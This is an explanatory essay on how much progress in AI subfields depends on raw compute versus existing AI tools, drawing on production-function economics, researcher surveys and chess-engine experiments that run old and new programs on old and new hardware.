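# How much progress in different AI subfields depends on raw compute and how much on existing AI tools

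## Two ways in which AI research depends on computers

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) need raw computation to train systems and test ideas. They also use existing AI systems, such as a trained image model that a new project can build on or a program that writes code. Fields within AI differ in how much they gain from each. Some speed up when chips get faster, while others benefit little from new chips but speed up when a better model is released. To predict how a chip shortage would affect AI research, one has to know which fields depend most on computation.

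On 6 February 2016, ESRogs, a member of LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a common topic, posted *Request for help with economic analysis related to AI forecasting*. ESRogs asked how much existing AI systems help people build more capable ones, and wanted a trend line for the share of AI research and development that machines do, hoping to estimate when they would do most of it. ESRogs placed AI systems on a continuum that starts with pocket calculators, so the share, though seemingly small in 2016, was already above zero and presumably rising.

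ESRogs found this hard to measure. One could count how many of researchers' tasks computers have taken over, but the tasks change. For example, designing one kind of system may require solving many integrals, while designing its successor may require none. ESRogs therefore looked for an aggregate measure, such as the energy that computers and human brains use or the split of a research budget between computing and wages, but then found a reason to distrust the budget split as well.

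A commenter suggested asking researchers how much longer their work would take with a slide rule. Another objected that the answer would be "infinity", since nobody can do AI work by slide rule. The commenter who replied to that objection described a range, with theory at one end and, at the other, people who spend their days waiting for code to compile or who rent time on a supercomputer. As an example of theory, the commenter thought Nick Bostrom could have written most of *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, on a typewriter and from printed research. The commenter then asked which subfields would be impossible without today's computers, which kinds of research faster computers make possible, and which kinds depend on existing AI.

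The same commenter reported spending an hour or two on a program of about 50 lines and a day or two on one of about 200 lines. A faster machine would have saved almost none of that time, because it went into thinking and debugging. In 2016, computers seemed to matter little for this kind of work. Now that AI systems write and debug code, it looks like better AI can speed it up a great deal, while faster chips alone still cannot.

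Another commenter in the thread argued that hardware comes first. In this account, graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, made computers 10 to 50 times faster for neural networks within a few years. Until then, researchers had believed that very deep networks could not learn, because the training signal faded as it passed through the layers. With faster machines, people tried anyway, found better starting values for the networks' weights, and ended up with methods that train quickly even on slow computers. Researchers could have found those starting values in the 1990s. This is a forum recollection, not a study, and it leaves open how much of the delay came from lack of interest. Still, any measurement has to allow for the possibility that extra computation can lead to a discovery that then reduces the need for computation.

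### What counts as compute and what counts as a tool

*Compute* means the computation available to or used in a piece of research. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs, or in GPU-hours. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models how AI might speed up its own development, distinguishes three uses of compute. *Training compute* is used to train a model that its makers mean to release or use. *Experiment compute* is used to test ideas before the final training run. *Inference compute* is used to run a trained model, including an AI agent, which carries out a chain of actions such as writing, testing and correcting a program.

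An *AI tool* is an existing AI system or trained model that researchers use in their work. This definition is narrower than the continuum ESRogs had in mind and excludes calculators, compilers and debuggers. Such software still matters. One commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that an undergraduate with a modern language and debugger can build in hours what once took people with doctorates weeks, and that faster hardware explains only part of the gain. Because ordinary software is neither compute nor AI, a careful study has to hold it constant or risk crediting its effects to compute or AI tools.

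It is clearer to treat better algorithms separately from existing AI systems. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets people reach the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. AI research mainly produces algorithmic progress. A new method becomes a tool once someone has trained a model with it and other researchers have started using that model.

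Research is *compute-bound* if more compute of its own would speed it up more than better AI tools would, and *tool-bound* if the reverse is true. These are working labels for the two ends of a range, not settled terms in the literature. A team's place in that range depends on whether it would speed up more with twice the GPU-hours and the same tools, or with the next generation of tools and the same GPU-hours.

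Compute and tools are hard to compare because tool quality, unlike GPU-hours, has no natural unit. Nobody knows what would make one coding agent twice as good as another. One can compare a year's growth in affordable compute with a year's improvement in tools, which is often what a forecaster wants, but the result applies only to that year. A field can be compute-bound in a year of rapid chip-building and tool-bound in the next, even if the nature of its work has not changed.

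Chip engineers apply "compute-bound" to programs rather than to fields of research. AMD's *Understanding GPU performance*, a guide for programmers, calls a program compute-bound when the speed of the chip's arithmetic limits it, and memory-bound when the chip cannot fetch data from memory fast enough. The two problems have different remedies. Engineers at NVIDIA, for instance, moved one scientific program from memory-bound to compute-bound by restructuring its loops, so that it did 20 operations for every byte fetched instead of about 7. The distinction does not affect whether a field of research is compute-bound, because a researcher who waits three weeks for a training run is short of compute whether the chips spend that time doing arithmetic or fetching data.

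### Elasticities and production functions

Economists measure how strongly an output responds to an input by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If one per cent more compute makes research go 0.2 per cent faster, the elasticity of research with respect to compute is 0.2. If the elasticity stays the same over larger changes, multiplying compute by some factor multiplies the pace of research by that factor raised to the power 0.2. Doubling compute then multiplies the pace by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 1.58.

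Using the elasticity also resolves a complaint from the thread, that asking how much of AI research computers do is like asking how much of one's driving the tyres do and how much the transmission. Credit can't be divided between the two because a car needs both to move, but it does make sense to ask how much farther the car would go with slightly better tyres and the same transmission.

A *production function* is a formula that gives research output from its inputs. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, fitted one to research in computer vision. In simplified form it reads

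Y = B · K^β · L^γ

where Y is research progress in a given time, K is compute, L is the input of researchers, and B collects everything else that makes research more or less fruitful. The exponent β is the elasticity with respect to compute and γ the elasticity with respect to researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues include a further factor for the existing stock of knowledge, because past discoveries may make later ones easier or harder to find. For comparisons between teams at one moment that factor is the same for everybody, and B can absorb it. *Research productivity*, meaning progress per researcher in a given time, is Y divided by L. With the number of researchers fixed, it rises and falls by the same percentage as Y.

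This formula carries a strong assumption. The exponents never change, so each doubling of compute brings the same proportional gain as the last, without end, however few researchers there are to think about the results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general form that drops the assumption:

Y = B · [a · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

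Here a is a weight between 0 and 1, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, a number for how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is below 1, compute and researchers are complements: more of one is worth little without more of the other. When σ is above 1 they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. At σ = 1 the expression turns into the simpler formula, with a and 1−a as its exponents. (Whitfill and Wu also estimate σ for four AI companies, and their results fall on both sides of 1.)

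Researchers with little compute may be able to make up for the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully and trying ideas on small models first. The argument against this is that an idea must eventually be tested at full size, and careful thinking can't replace that test.

This example shows the effect of σ in three hypothetical fields. Each starts with an output of 1, from one unit of compute and one unit of researchers, weighted equally. Only the amount of compute then changes.

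| σ | Output with a tenth of the compute | Output with twice the compute | Output with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.46 | 4.33 |

All three fields have an elasticity of 0.5 at the start, so a modest increase in compute raises their output by about the same amount. Large changes affect them differently. In the field with σ = 0.5, output stays below 2 however much compute is added, because there are too few researchers to use it. Output in this field also falls the most when compute is scarce. With no compute at all, output drops to zero in the fields with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, while the field with σ = 2 keeps a quarter of its output.

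Two of the commenter's questions need separate answers. Whether a subfield would be impossible without computers depends on what happens when compute falls to almost nothing. Whether faster computers would speed up its progress depends on what happens when compute grows from its current level. The subfield hurt most by losing its computers may also be the one that benefits least from faster ones, and the word "dependence" is used for both effects.

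### Why the share of a budget does not settle the matter

The share of a laboratory's money that goes on compute is not a reliable measure of how much its research depends on compute, because technical improvement can either lower or raise that share. ESRogs made this point with two tasks, and round numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a project spends $50,000 on computers and $50,000 on researchers. If the computers' work becomes half as expensive and everybody goes on doing the same tasks, computers account for $25,000 of the $75,000 total, and their share drops from a half to a third. If prices instead stay the same and the researchers hand over to the computers work that had cost $20,000 in wages and now costs $5,000 in computing, computers account for $55,000 of the $85,000 total, or about 65 per cent.

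Economics has a standard analysis of the kind ESRogs asked about, and σ is central to it. A laboratory that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will buy compute and hire researchers until the last dollar spent on either brings the same progress. Whitfill and Wu use the general formula to show that compute per researcher is then proportional to (w/r)^σ, where w is the wage of a researcher and r is the price of a unit of compute. Multiplying compute by r and the number of researchers by w shows that the ratio of compute spending to wages is proportional to (w/r)^(σ−1).

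When compute halves in price, w/r doubles, and the ratio of compute spending to wages changes by a factor of 2^(σ−1). Start from an even split:

- At σ = 0.5 the factor is about 0.71, and compute's share of the budget falls to about 41 per cent.
- At σ = 1 the factor is 1, and the share stays at 50 per cent.
- At σ = 2 the factor is 2, and the share rises to about 67 per cent.

At the lower price, all three laboratories use more compute per researcher, by factors of about 1.4, 2 and 4. But the share falls in the field where researchers can least easily replace compute, and rises in the field where they can most easily replace it. Anyone who measured dependence by the share would conclude that the first field was becoming less dependent on compute, even though a shortage would hurt that field most.

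ESRogs's two tasks fit into the same scheme. In the first, nobody adjusts the mix of computers and people, which is the extreme case σ = 0. In the second, a task has moved from people to machines, which raises the weight a in the formula and has nothing to do with prices. The simple formula (with exponents a and b) that one commenter proposed as a model for ESRogs to work with is too simple for this purpose. Under it, compute's share of spending is always a/(a+b), whatever compute costs, so the share could change only if the exponents changed.

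An input's share of spending is still useful where accounts are available and experiments are not. Cunningham and colleagues show that this share equals the input's elasticity when a laboratory minimises cost and doubling all inputs doubles research effort. If compute takes 60 per cent of such a laboratory's research budget, one per cent more compute adds 0.6 per cent to research effort. Even if a laboratory does not spend optimally, we can infer from its budget what its managers believe about the value of each input.

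What the share gives, however, is the elasticity at one point, and the three fields in the table above have the same elasticity at their starting point and very different prospects. It also gives only a ratio when returns are not constant. Under the simple formula compute's share is β/(β+γ), as Besiroglu and colleagues note. A field with β = γ = 0.3 and a field with β = γ = 0.1 would both spend half their money on compute, yet an extra one per cent of compute does three times as much for the first as for the second. (Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by separating research effort, for which they assume constant returns, from the discoveries that the effort yields.)

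A simpler objection is that the budget lets us compare compute with wages, but the question is how compute compares with tools. A GPU bill doesn't show whether the GPUs ran experiments or a coding agent, and a model that a researcher downloads for free doesn't appear on any bill.

### Tools contain compute, and tools use it

Neither formula has a separate term for tools. Whitfill, replying to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the most general way to include them. In his version, L is effective labour instead of headcount, and it depends on the number of human researchers, the inference compute available (which sets how many AI systems can run) and the training compute behind those systems (which sets how good they are). Better algorithms get more out of both kinds of compute. Two of the three inputs are compute, so compute and tools are harder to separate than the labels suggest.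 Two complications follow, and both occur in every field.

First, building an AI tool takes compute, which someone else has already used. A university group that starts from a published image model may need a single GPU for a week, while the model's developers may have kept a large cluster busy for months. The group's research hardly depends on compute if we count only its own GPU-hours, but it depends a good deal, indirectly, on the compute the developers used earlier.

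Elasticities give a way to do the tracing. Cunningham and colleagues treat AI research as a network in which each input feeds the next, and along any path through the network the elasticities multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that one per cent more training compute at the developer makes the tool 0.4 per cent better on some scale, and that a tool one per cent better on that scale makes the group's research 0.5 per cent faster. Then the elasticity of the group's research with respect to the developer's compute is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the group's elasticity with respect to its own compute is 0.05, the group is tool-bound, and most of its exposure to the chip market runs through a company it may never have dealt with. (The choice of scale for tool quality, awkward elsewhere, drops out of this product.)

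In the short term, a sudden shortage of chips leaves existing tools as good as they were. A research group that relies on them would notice the shortage only when the next model arrived late or was weaker than expected. The value of a tool also can't be reduced entirely to past compute, because a model's abilities depend on algorithms and data too. Two models trained five years apart with the same amount of compute are therefore not equally useful.

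Second, running a tool uses compute now. The amount is trivial for a small image model but not for an agent that works through a long research task. It is also partly a matter of choice, since the same agent can often do better if it runs for longer. OpenAI, for example, sells its GPT-5.6 models with a setting that gives them extra time to explore alternatives and to check and revise their work. A laboratory can also run more copies of an agent side by side. In both cases the tool stays the same and the compute goes up, so any gain in speed counts as a response to compute. If the laboratory switches to a better agent and keeps its GPU-hours constant, the gain counts as a response to the tool. In practice, laboratories tend to do both in the same month, so an observer who sees only the faster research cannot tell how much each change contributed.

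Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning models writing code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it was at most one per cent six months earlier, and may have been far less. The current share is unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any laboratory spends on inference for research. OpenAI also says demand for its models is growing faster than the capacity to run them. Under those conditions, agents and experiments compete for the same chips, so a laboratory that relies more on its tools may be shorter of compute than before.

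## What AI researchers say limits their work

Laboratories publish little about how they divide their chips between experiments and tools, but researchers can say what delays them. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States how much compute they used and what they did when they ran short. CSET published a full report in 2023, and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) presented the main results with statistical tests in *Resource Democratization*. Most respondents ranked compute behind people and data among their concerns, although Gelles and colleagues had expected it to come first.

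### Whom CSET asked

CSET compiled a list of 27,172 authors with US affiliations and known email addresses who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Academics dominated that list, so CSET added a second list of 3,894 people from industry, found by searching LinkedIn for AI job titles and for technical staff at 46 AI start-ups. CSET ran three pilots in late spring 2022, sent out the main survey in June and followed up with 50 people in July.

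CSET used 410 complete and 123 partial responses. If it wrote to everybody on the two lists, fewer than 2 per cent replied, and those who did may have had stronger feelings about compute than those who didn't. CSET left out another 47 responses gathered through its own networks, but its core results were the same when it included them. This is mildly reassuring, though people who answer a request from a contact may be no more typical than the other respondents.

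Of those who finished the survey, 274 worked in academia, 120 in industry and 14 in government. Respondents could name several fields, and 151 named computer vision, 143 natural language processing, 80 reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), 72 robotics and 160 something else.

### What they said

CSET asked each respondent about the project that had contributed most to their field in the previous five years. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, while 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute and 51 per cent of unique data. For 67 per cent of respondents, the most significant project was also the one that had used the most compute, so the lower figure for compute was not the result of respondents picking small projects.

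Respondents also said what they would spend money on first if their current project's budget doubled. Fifty-two per cent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

Researchers had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or suitable researchers than for lack of compute. In fact, 43 per cent had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the past two years. But 76 per cent had revised an ongoing project for that reason at least "sometimes", about as often as they had for lack of researchers. A shortage of compute therefore changes a project more often than it prevents one. The revised project still produces a paper, and nobody knows how much better the original would have been.

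None of these figures is an elasticity. The importance ratings are especially far from one, since researchers would presumably also rate electricity as extremely important, even though more of it would not speed them up. The budget question is better because it is about what extra money would buy, but the answer depends on who pays for what. Among the academics, 82 per cent used machines on their institution's premises, and 46 per cent used nothing else. A professor whose university has already bought the GPUs has a good reason to spend a grant on a postdoc, even if her work depends heavily on those GPUs.

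These questions also compare compute with people and data, but leave out existing AI systems. The closest respondents came to favoring tools was in the free comments, where some mentioned open-source, pretrained versions of GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's models for text and images, as something government could provide.

### Differences between fields

The survey by Gelles and colleagues covers vision, language, reinforcement learning and robotics, but gives no firm ranking of which lacks compute most. They put the comparisons between subfields in an online appendix. In the paper itself, they single out language modellers, heavy users of compute and a few other groups as having distinct needs or preferences, but say the samples are too small for strong conclusions about any of them.

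With groups of this size, if about half of the researchers in each field gave a particular answer, the percentages for vision and language would have to differ by about 11 points before one could reasonably rule out chance. Those for reinforcement learning and robotics would have to differ by about 16 points. These figures assume that the groups don't overlap and that everyone answered the question. A difference between fields could also be a difference between universities and companies, because a larger share of the academics worked in robotics and reinforcement learning, while a large share of the industry respondents worked on language.

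The difference between academic and industry researchers was smaller than Gelles and colleagues expected. Academics had spent less money on their most compute-intensive project but reported about as many GPU-hours. They were more likely to report that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over two years, but they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would hold back their work in the next decade. GPU-hours don't measure the quality of the GPU, so academics may have used slower chips for a similar number of hours.

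### Researchers choose projects that fit their machines

The clearest pattern in the survey is that researchers who had used the most GPU-hours were the most worried about getting enough compute in future, and the academics among them worried most. Heavy users also changed their plans more often because they lacked compute, and more often said it would be their top priority if they had a bigger budget.

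Compute may limit more than a minority of heavy users, because researchers choose their projects knowing what machines they have. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Two of the survey's designers, Gelles and Kinoshita, explained their findings the same way in an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They said that academics without much compute had already settled into subfields and projects that need little of it, but that the next set of researchers might still benefit from more.

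Suppose a researcher has 1,000 GPU-hours a year and time for one project. A small project would need 500 GPU-hours and yield 6 units of progress, while a large one would need 10,000 and yield 10. She does the small one and truthfully reports that she has never had to reject a project for lack of compute, because she never seriously considered the large one. Doubling or halving her compute would not change her output, so by the definition in the previous section, the elasticity of her research with respect to compute is zero. But ten times the compute would let her do the large project, which would raise her output by two-thirds.

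Her answer is accurate about a modest shortage this year, but it is useless as a forecast of what much cheaper hardware would do over ten years, because by then she or her students would be choosing from a different list of projects. A low reported constraint therefore doesn't show that progress depends little on compute. Heavy users can mislead in the opposite direction, because their complaints show that they have reached the limit of their machines but not how much progress another GPU-hour would bring.

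Language researchers had given similar answers a year earlier. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 312 of them in July 2021 for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*. In the survey, 57.4 per cent said that a lack of compute had prevented them from running experiments important to one of their projects in the previous year. Of those who gave a number, 62 per cent had access to fewer than eight GPUs. Researchers at small companies had among the fewest GPUs but seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments, as one would expect if they plan their work around the machines they have.

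The 57.4 per cent is not comparable with CSET's figures, so it does not show that language research is unusually short of compute. Lee and colleagues asked a different question and say their sample is not representative. They advertised a survey about the costs of computing, which is likely to attract people who find those costs a problem. Smaller versions of large trained models are a tool that would relieve a shortage of compute, and 76 per cent thought their work would benefit if developers released them along with the full-sized ones. This may be the survey's most useful result for the present question.

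Gelles and colleagues warn that a general government offer of compute could widen the gap between researchers who use a lot and those who use little, because those who already use a lot may be the most eager to take it up. The pilot National AI Research Resource is a US government programme that gives researchers access to computers. CSET later put its initial capacity at about 5,000 H100s, a type of NVIDIA chip for AI, which is less than a fifth of a chip for each author on CSET's first list.

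### The same question about the whole field

In the summer of 2022, while CSET was collecting its answers, the research group AI Impacts asked about the past progress of AI as a whole in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and got 738 responses, some of them partial. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, some of which asked how much less progress there would have been if one input had been scarcer.

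| Imagined change | Median answer: progress lost |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort over the past decade | 25% |
| Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |
| Half as much effort on training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |

According to these answers, more expensive hardware would have hurt progress the most and having fewer researchers the least. However, the two changes are not equal in size, since hardware in the imagined history ends up four times as expensive as it really was, while the number of researchers only halves.

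The simple production function from the previous section allows a fairer comparison. Losing a quarter of progress with half the researchers means 0.5^γ = 0.75, so the elasticity γ is about 0.42. If laboratories had spent the same amount on hardware, they would have had a quarter of the compute by the end of the period, and 0.25^β = 0.4 gives a β of about 0.66. The respondents' answers imply an even higher β, because the price gap would have been small in the early years. So by this measure too, progress depends more on hardware than on the number of researchers.

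The funding answer does not match these two elasticities, though. Half the money would buy roughly half the researchers and half the compute, which by these elasticities would reduce progress by about 53 per cent, but the median respondent put the loss at 35 per cent. Different people answered the different questions, and medians need not add up, but a gap this large suggests that the answers are not reliable measurements. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods also reports that answers in earlier editions changed with the framing of a question. The elasticities for computer vision deserve more weight because they come from the results of real models.

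AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents again thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most and halving researcher effort the least, though this time algorithms also ranked at the bottom. The answers for the five inputs were fairly close together, which the paper treats as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress. The paper also reports suspiciously many answers of exactly 0 or 100 per cent and attributes this to some people misunderstanding the question.

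Researchers ranked people first in CSET's survey and close to last in AI Impacts', partly because CSET mostly asked about respondents' own work. When CSET asked about the field, compute came first there too. In that survey, 59 per cent strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress, against 47 per cent for data, 32 per cent for more researchers and 31 per cent for better algorithms. Both groups may well be right. Compute can drive progress in a field where most researchers do not feel short of it, because a few projects that use a great deal of compute can produce methods and trained models on which thousands of others build, and the people who build on them need skill and data more than GPUs.

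CSET's respondents expected a change over the next decade. Only 40 per cent strongly agreed that compute would drive progress, while 53 per cent strongly agreed that better algorithms would. Researchers invent algorithms, so they had some interest in this prediction. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the survey, CSET itself cautioned about self-interest and self-importance in the answers.

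In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked experts how unlimited compute would affect the pace of AI research. Just over half (51.2 per cent) expected the pace to at least double. The rest expected a surprisingly small effect. They must think that another input would limit progress, which means that the elasticity of substitution between compute and other inputs is below 1.

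### After ChatGPT

CSET finished its fieldwork four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Musser, the lead author of the full report, argued in an opinion piece for The Hill that policy should be suited to the whole field, "not just to a few important but anomalous language models". Few papers were about such models at the time. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted papers on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many uses. These made up about 2 per cent of the papers accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022 and about 35 per cent in 2024.

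The conferences mostly publish on machine learning and language, so the rise may be smaller in AI as a whole. Still, CSET sampled researchers who published between 2016 and 2021, and the field's main subject has changed since then. Hao and colleagues used a language model to extract details from the papers and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers between September and December 2024. They found a median of only four GPUs per accepted paper. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers of GPUs.

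Most of these researchers worked with models that were already trained. About 49 per cent of the papers dealt with running such models and 36 per cent with adapting or analysing them. Only 13 per cent dealt with pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, and these used significantly more GPUs than the others. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU use between subjects such as language, vision and security. The need for compute seems to depend more on whether a researcher trains a model from scratch than on the subject.

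However, the evidence by subfield is limited. Language accounted for 86 per cent of the papers and vision for under 6 per cent. Only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used, so if vision papers were typical, about 60 of them did. Robotics and reinforcement learning had no separate categories.

Hao and colleagues asked researchers what they had used, not what they had lacked, so a median of four GPUs does not show that four are enough. Most ideas that needed 400 GPUs never became papers and so were not counted. Papers also often understate how many GPUs were used. In 140 cases where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's report, 46 per cent of authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated and 15 per cent had used fewer. Some of the extra GPUs may have run experiments that were left out of the papers.

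Institutions with more computing power tended to produce more cited papers, but they may also have had better-known researchers and more money. At ICLR, the only one of these conferences that publishes its rejected papers, rejected papers used somewhat less compute on average than accepted ones. But the two distributions were very similar, so compute alone would be a poor predictor of which papers are accepted.

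By 2026, surveys had begun to cover AI tools. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about their gains from these tools, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked how much more value people created with AI, as well as how much time they saved, because tools change which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour. Building it by hand might have taken a week, but she would never have spent that long on it, so counting a week's work as saved would exaggerate the benefit.

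AI tools such as coding agents also change what CSET's main result means. Half of its respondents would have spent new money first on researchers, programmers or engineers. Where a coding agent can do part of a programmer's job, a field that was short of people in 2022 may now gain a good deal from better tools. To measure this effect, a survey would have to ask the same researchers whether they would gain more from extra GPU-hours or from better tools, and what they would work on in each case. Without the second question, researchers who had long ago given up on large projects would again report that they had all the compute they needed.

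## Chess engines and logic solvers: old programs on new machines

In a few fields we can check researchers' opinions about what drove progress, because the old programs still run. We can run a 1990s chess engine (a program that chooses moves) on a current computer and a current engine on a 1990s computer, and see how well each one plays.

AI Impacts' *Research topic*, an agenda for work on forecasting AI, included several tests of this kind. One was to take a problem that researchers worked on in the 1980s and solve it again with modern methods on 1980s hardware. AI Impacts guessed that this would take about 2,000 hours and rated its value at 9 out of 10, the highest of the group. The reverse project, also 2,000 hours, was to give modern hardware to people who knew only the methods of the 1970s or 1980s. AI Impacts suggested students whose education was "incomplete in the right ways". A shorter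 project, at 80 hours, was to search old records for programs that had run on unusually large or small machines for their time.

### How to divide the gain

Chess players and engines have ratings on the Elo scale. A player rated D rating points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available game points, with a draw counting as half a point. A rating lead of 200 gives about three-quarters of the game points, and a lead of 400 gives about nine-tenths.

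A full swap experiment needs four ratings. These are invented:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| New engine | 2,900 | 3,500 |

The total gain is 1,100 points. If we change the computer first, hardware adds 300 points and software then adds 800. If we change the engine first, software adds 500 and hardware then adds 600. Both calculations are correct, but software contributes more in the first and hardware contributes more in the second. The difference arises because the new computer adds 300 more points to the new engine than to the old one, and those 300 points come from using the new computer and new engine together.

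Averaged over the two orders, hardware contributes 450 points and software 650. The 200-point difference equals the difference between the new engine on the old computer (2,900) and the old engine on the new computer (2,700). This is true whatever the four ratings are, so comparing these two crossed cases is enough to show which contributed more on average.

### Estimates from historical records

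*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which relied mostly on published results, found that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. According to AI Impacts' summary of the results, chess programs improved by around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with about half of that due to hardware, although the estimates are very noisy. Go programs improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year, again with about half due to hardware.

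*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes how Grace separated hardware gains from software gains in chess and Go. Grace estimated how much a program improves when its hardware doubles in speed, calculated how much the usual growth in hardware would have added, and attributed the rest to software. Any error in the estimated gain per doubling therefore changes the share attributed to software. Grace also called the estimates optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

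*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes a larger share of progress to hardware. It follows chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that ten times the compute goes with 242 more Elo points. The programs used 38 per cent more compute each year, which at that rate would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points they gained annually. But software improved over the same years, and a statistical fit can't easily separate the effects of two things that grow together, so some of the gain attributed to compute may be due to software.

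That is only part of the explanation. When planning the hardware for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, its engineers expected a tenfold speedup to add about 200 points. At that rate, compute would still account for about 28 of the 37.6 points a year. Grace's data show faster total progress, so more of it would be due to software.

Each doubling of compute also adds less playing strength as machines get faster. In a LessWrong comment, Hippke put the gain per doubling at about 300 rating points on very slow machines, about 70 in the range where engines normally operate, and about 30 on the fastest machines. An estimate of hardware's share of progress therefore depends on the period it covers.

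### New engines on old computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) simulated the speeds of older machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a strong open-source engine, could examine. At full speed, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. At the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994, its rating fell to 2,850, the same as world champion Garry Kasparov's. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, used 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed for chess.

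By this estimate, better software was worth a little over ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The advantage shrank on even older machines because, according to Hippke, a very slow computer can't do much with any algorithm.

In 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, repeated the test on a computer with a 200 MHz Pentium Pro processor and 64 MB of memory, which Hackaday's *Pitting A Modern Chess Engine On A Pentium PC* (2026) describes as a rather nice system for about 1995. Carlini used Stockfish and Crafty, an engine from 1996, and had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, modify both programs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software* gives these ratings on the Pentium Pro:

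| Engine | 1 second per move | 10 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty, original | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Crafty with modern features added by Claude | not given | 3,000 |
| Stockfish, changed only so that it would run | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Stockfish after further optimisation | 2,850 | 3,100 |

The original Crafty reached 2,600 on a Ryzen 7, a far newer processor than the Pentium. Tom's Hardware does not give the thinking time for that result. On the Pentium, ten times as long to think raised Crafty by 400 points, so a gain of only 200 from a much faster processor looks too small if Crafty had ten seconds on both. If Crafty had one second on the Ryzen, the optimised Stockfish on the Pentium beats it by 250 points, but the version that Carlini changed only so that it would run is 100 points behind. If Crafty had ten seconds, both versions of Stockfish are well ahead. The test favours software,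 but the margin depends on adapting the new program to the old machine, and at one second software wins only with that adaptation.

Fully separating the gains from hardware and software would also require Stockfish's rating on a modern computer, which Tom's Hardware puts at about 3,300 and Hackaday at about 3,700. Compared with the ten-second result on the Pentium, new hardware would add about 200 points to Stockfish's rating by the first estimate and about 600 by the second.

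Such disagreements are common because an Elo rating is meaningful only among players who have competed with one another, directly or through shared opponents. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate* (2026), a study of chess engines written by AI agents, warns that a rating of 1,800 among human players is not directly equivalent to 1,800 among engines. Rating differences within one experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between ratings from separate experiments.

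### Old engines on new computers

Testing an old engine on new hardware turned out to be harder than the reverse. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first matched Rebel 6, an old engine, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This shows that Stockfish is better but not by how much, because a rating can't be calculated for a player that always loses.

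Hippke then chose two engines closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those eight years, a good processor for under $1,000 had become about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. Hardware therefore contributed three doublings and software five, so by this measure hardware accounted for three-eighths of the gain and software for the rest.

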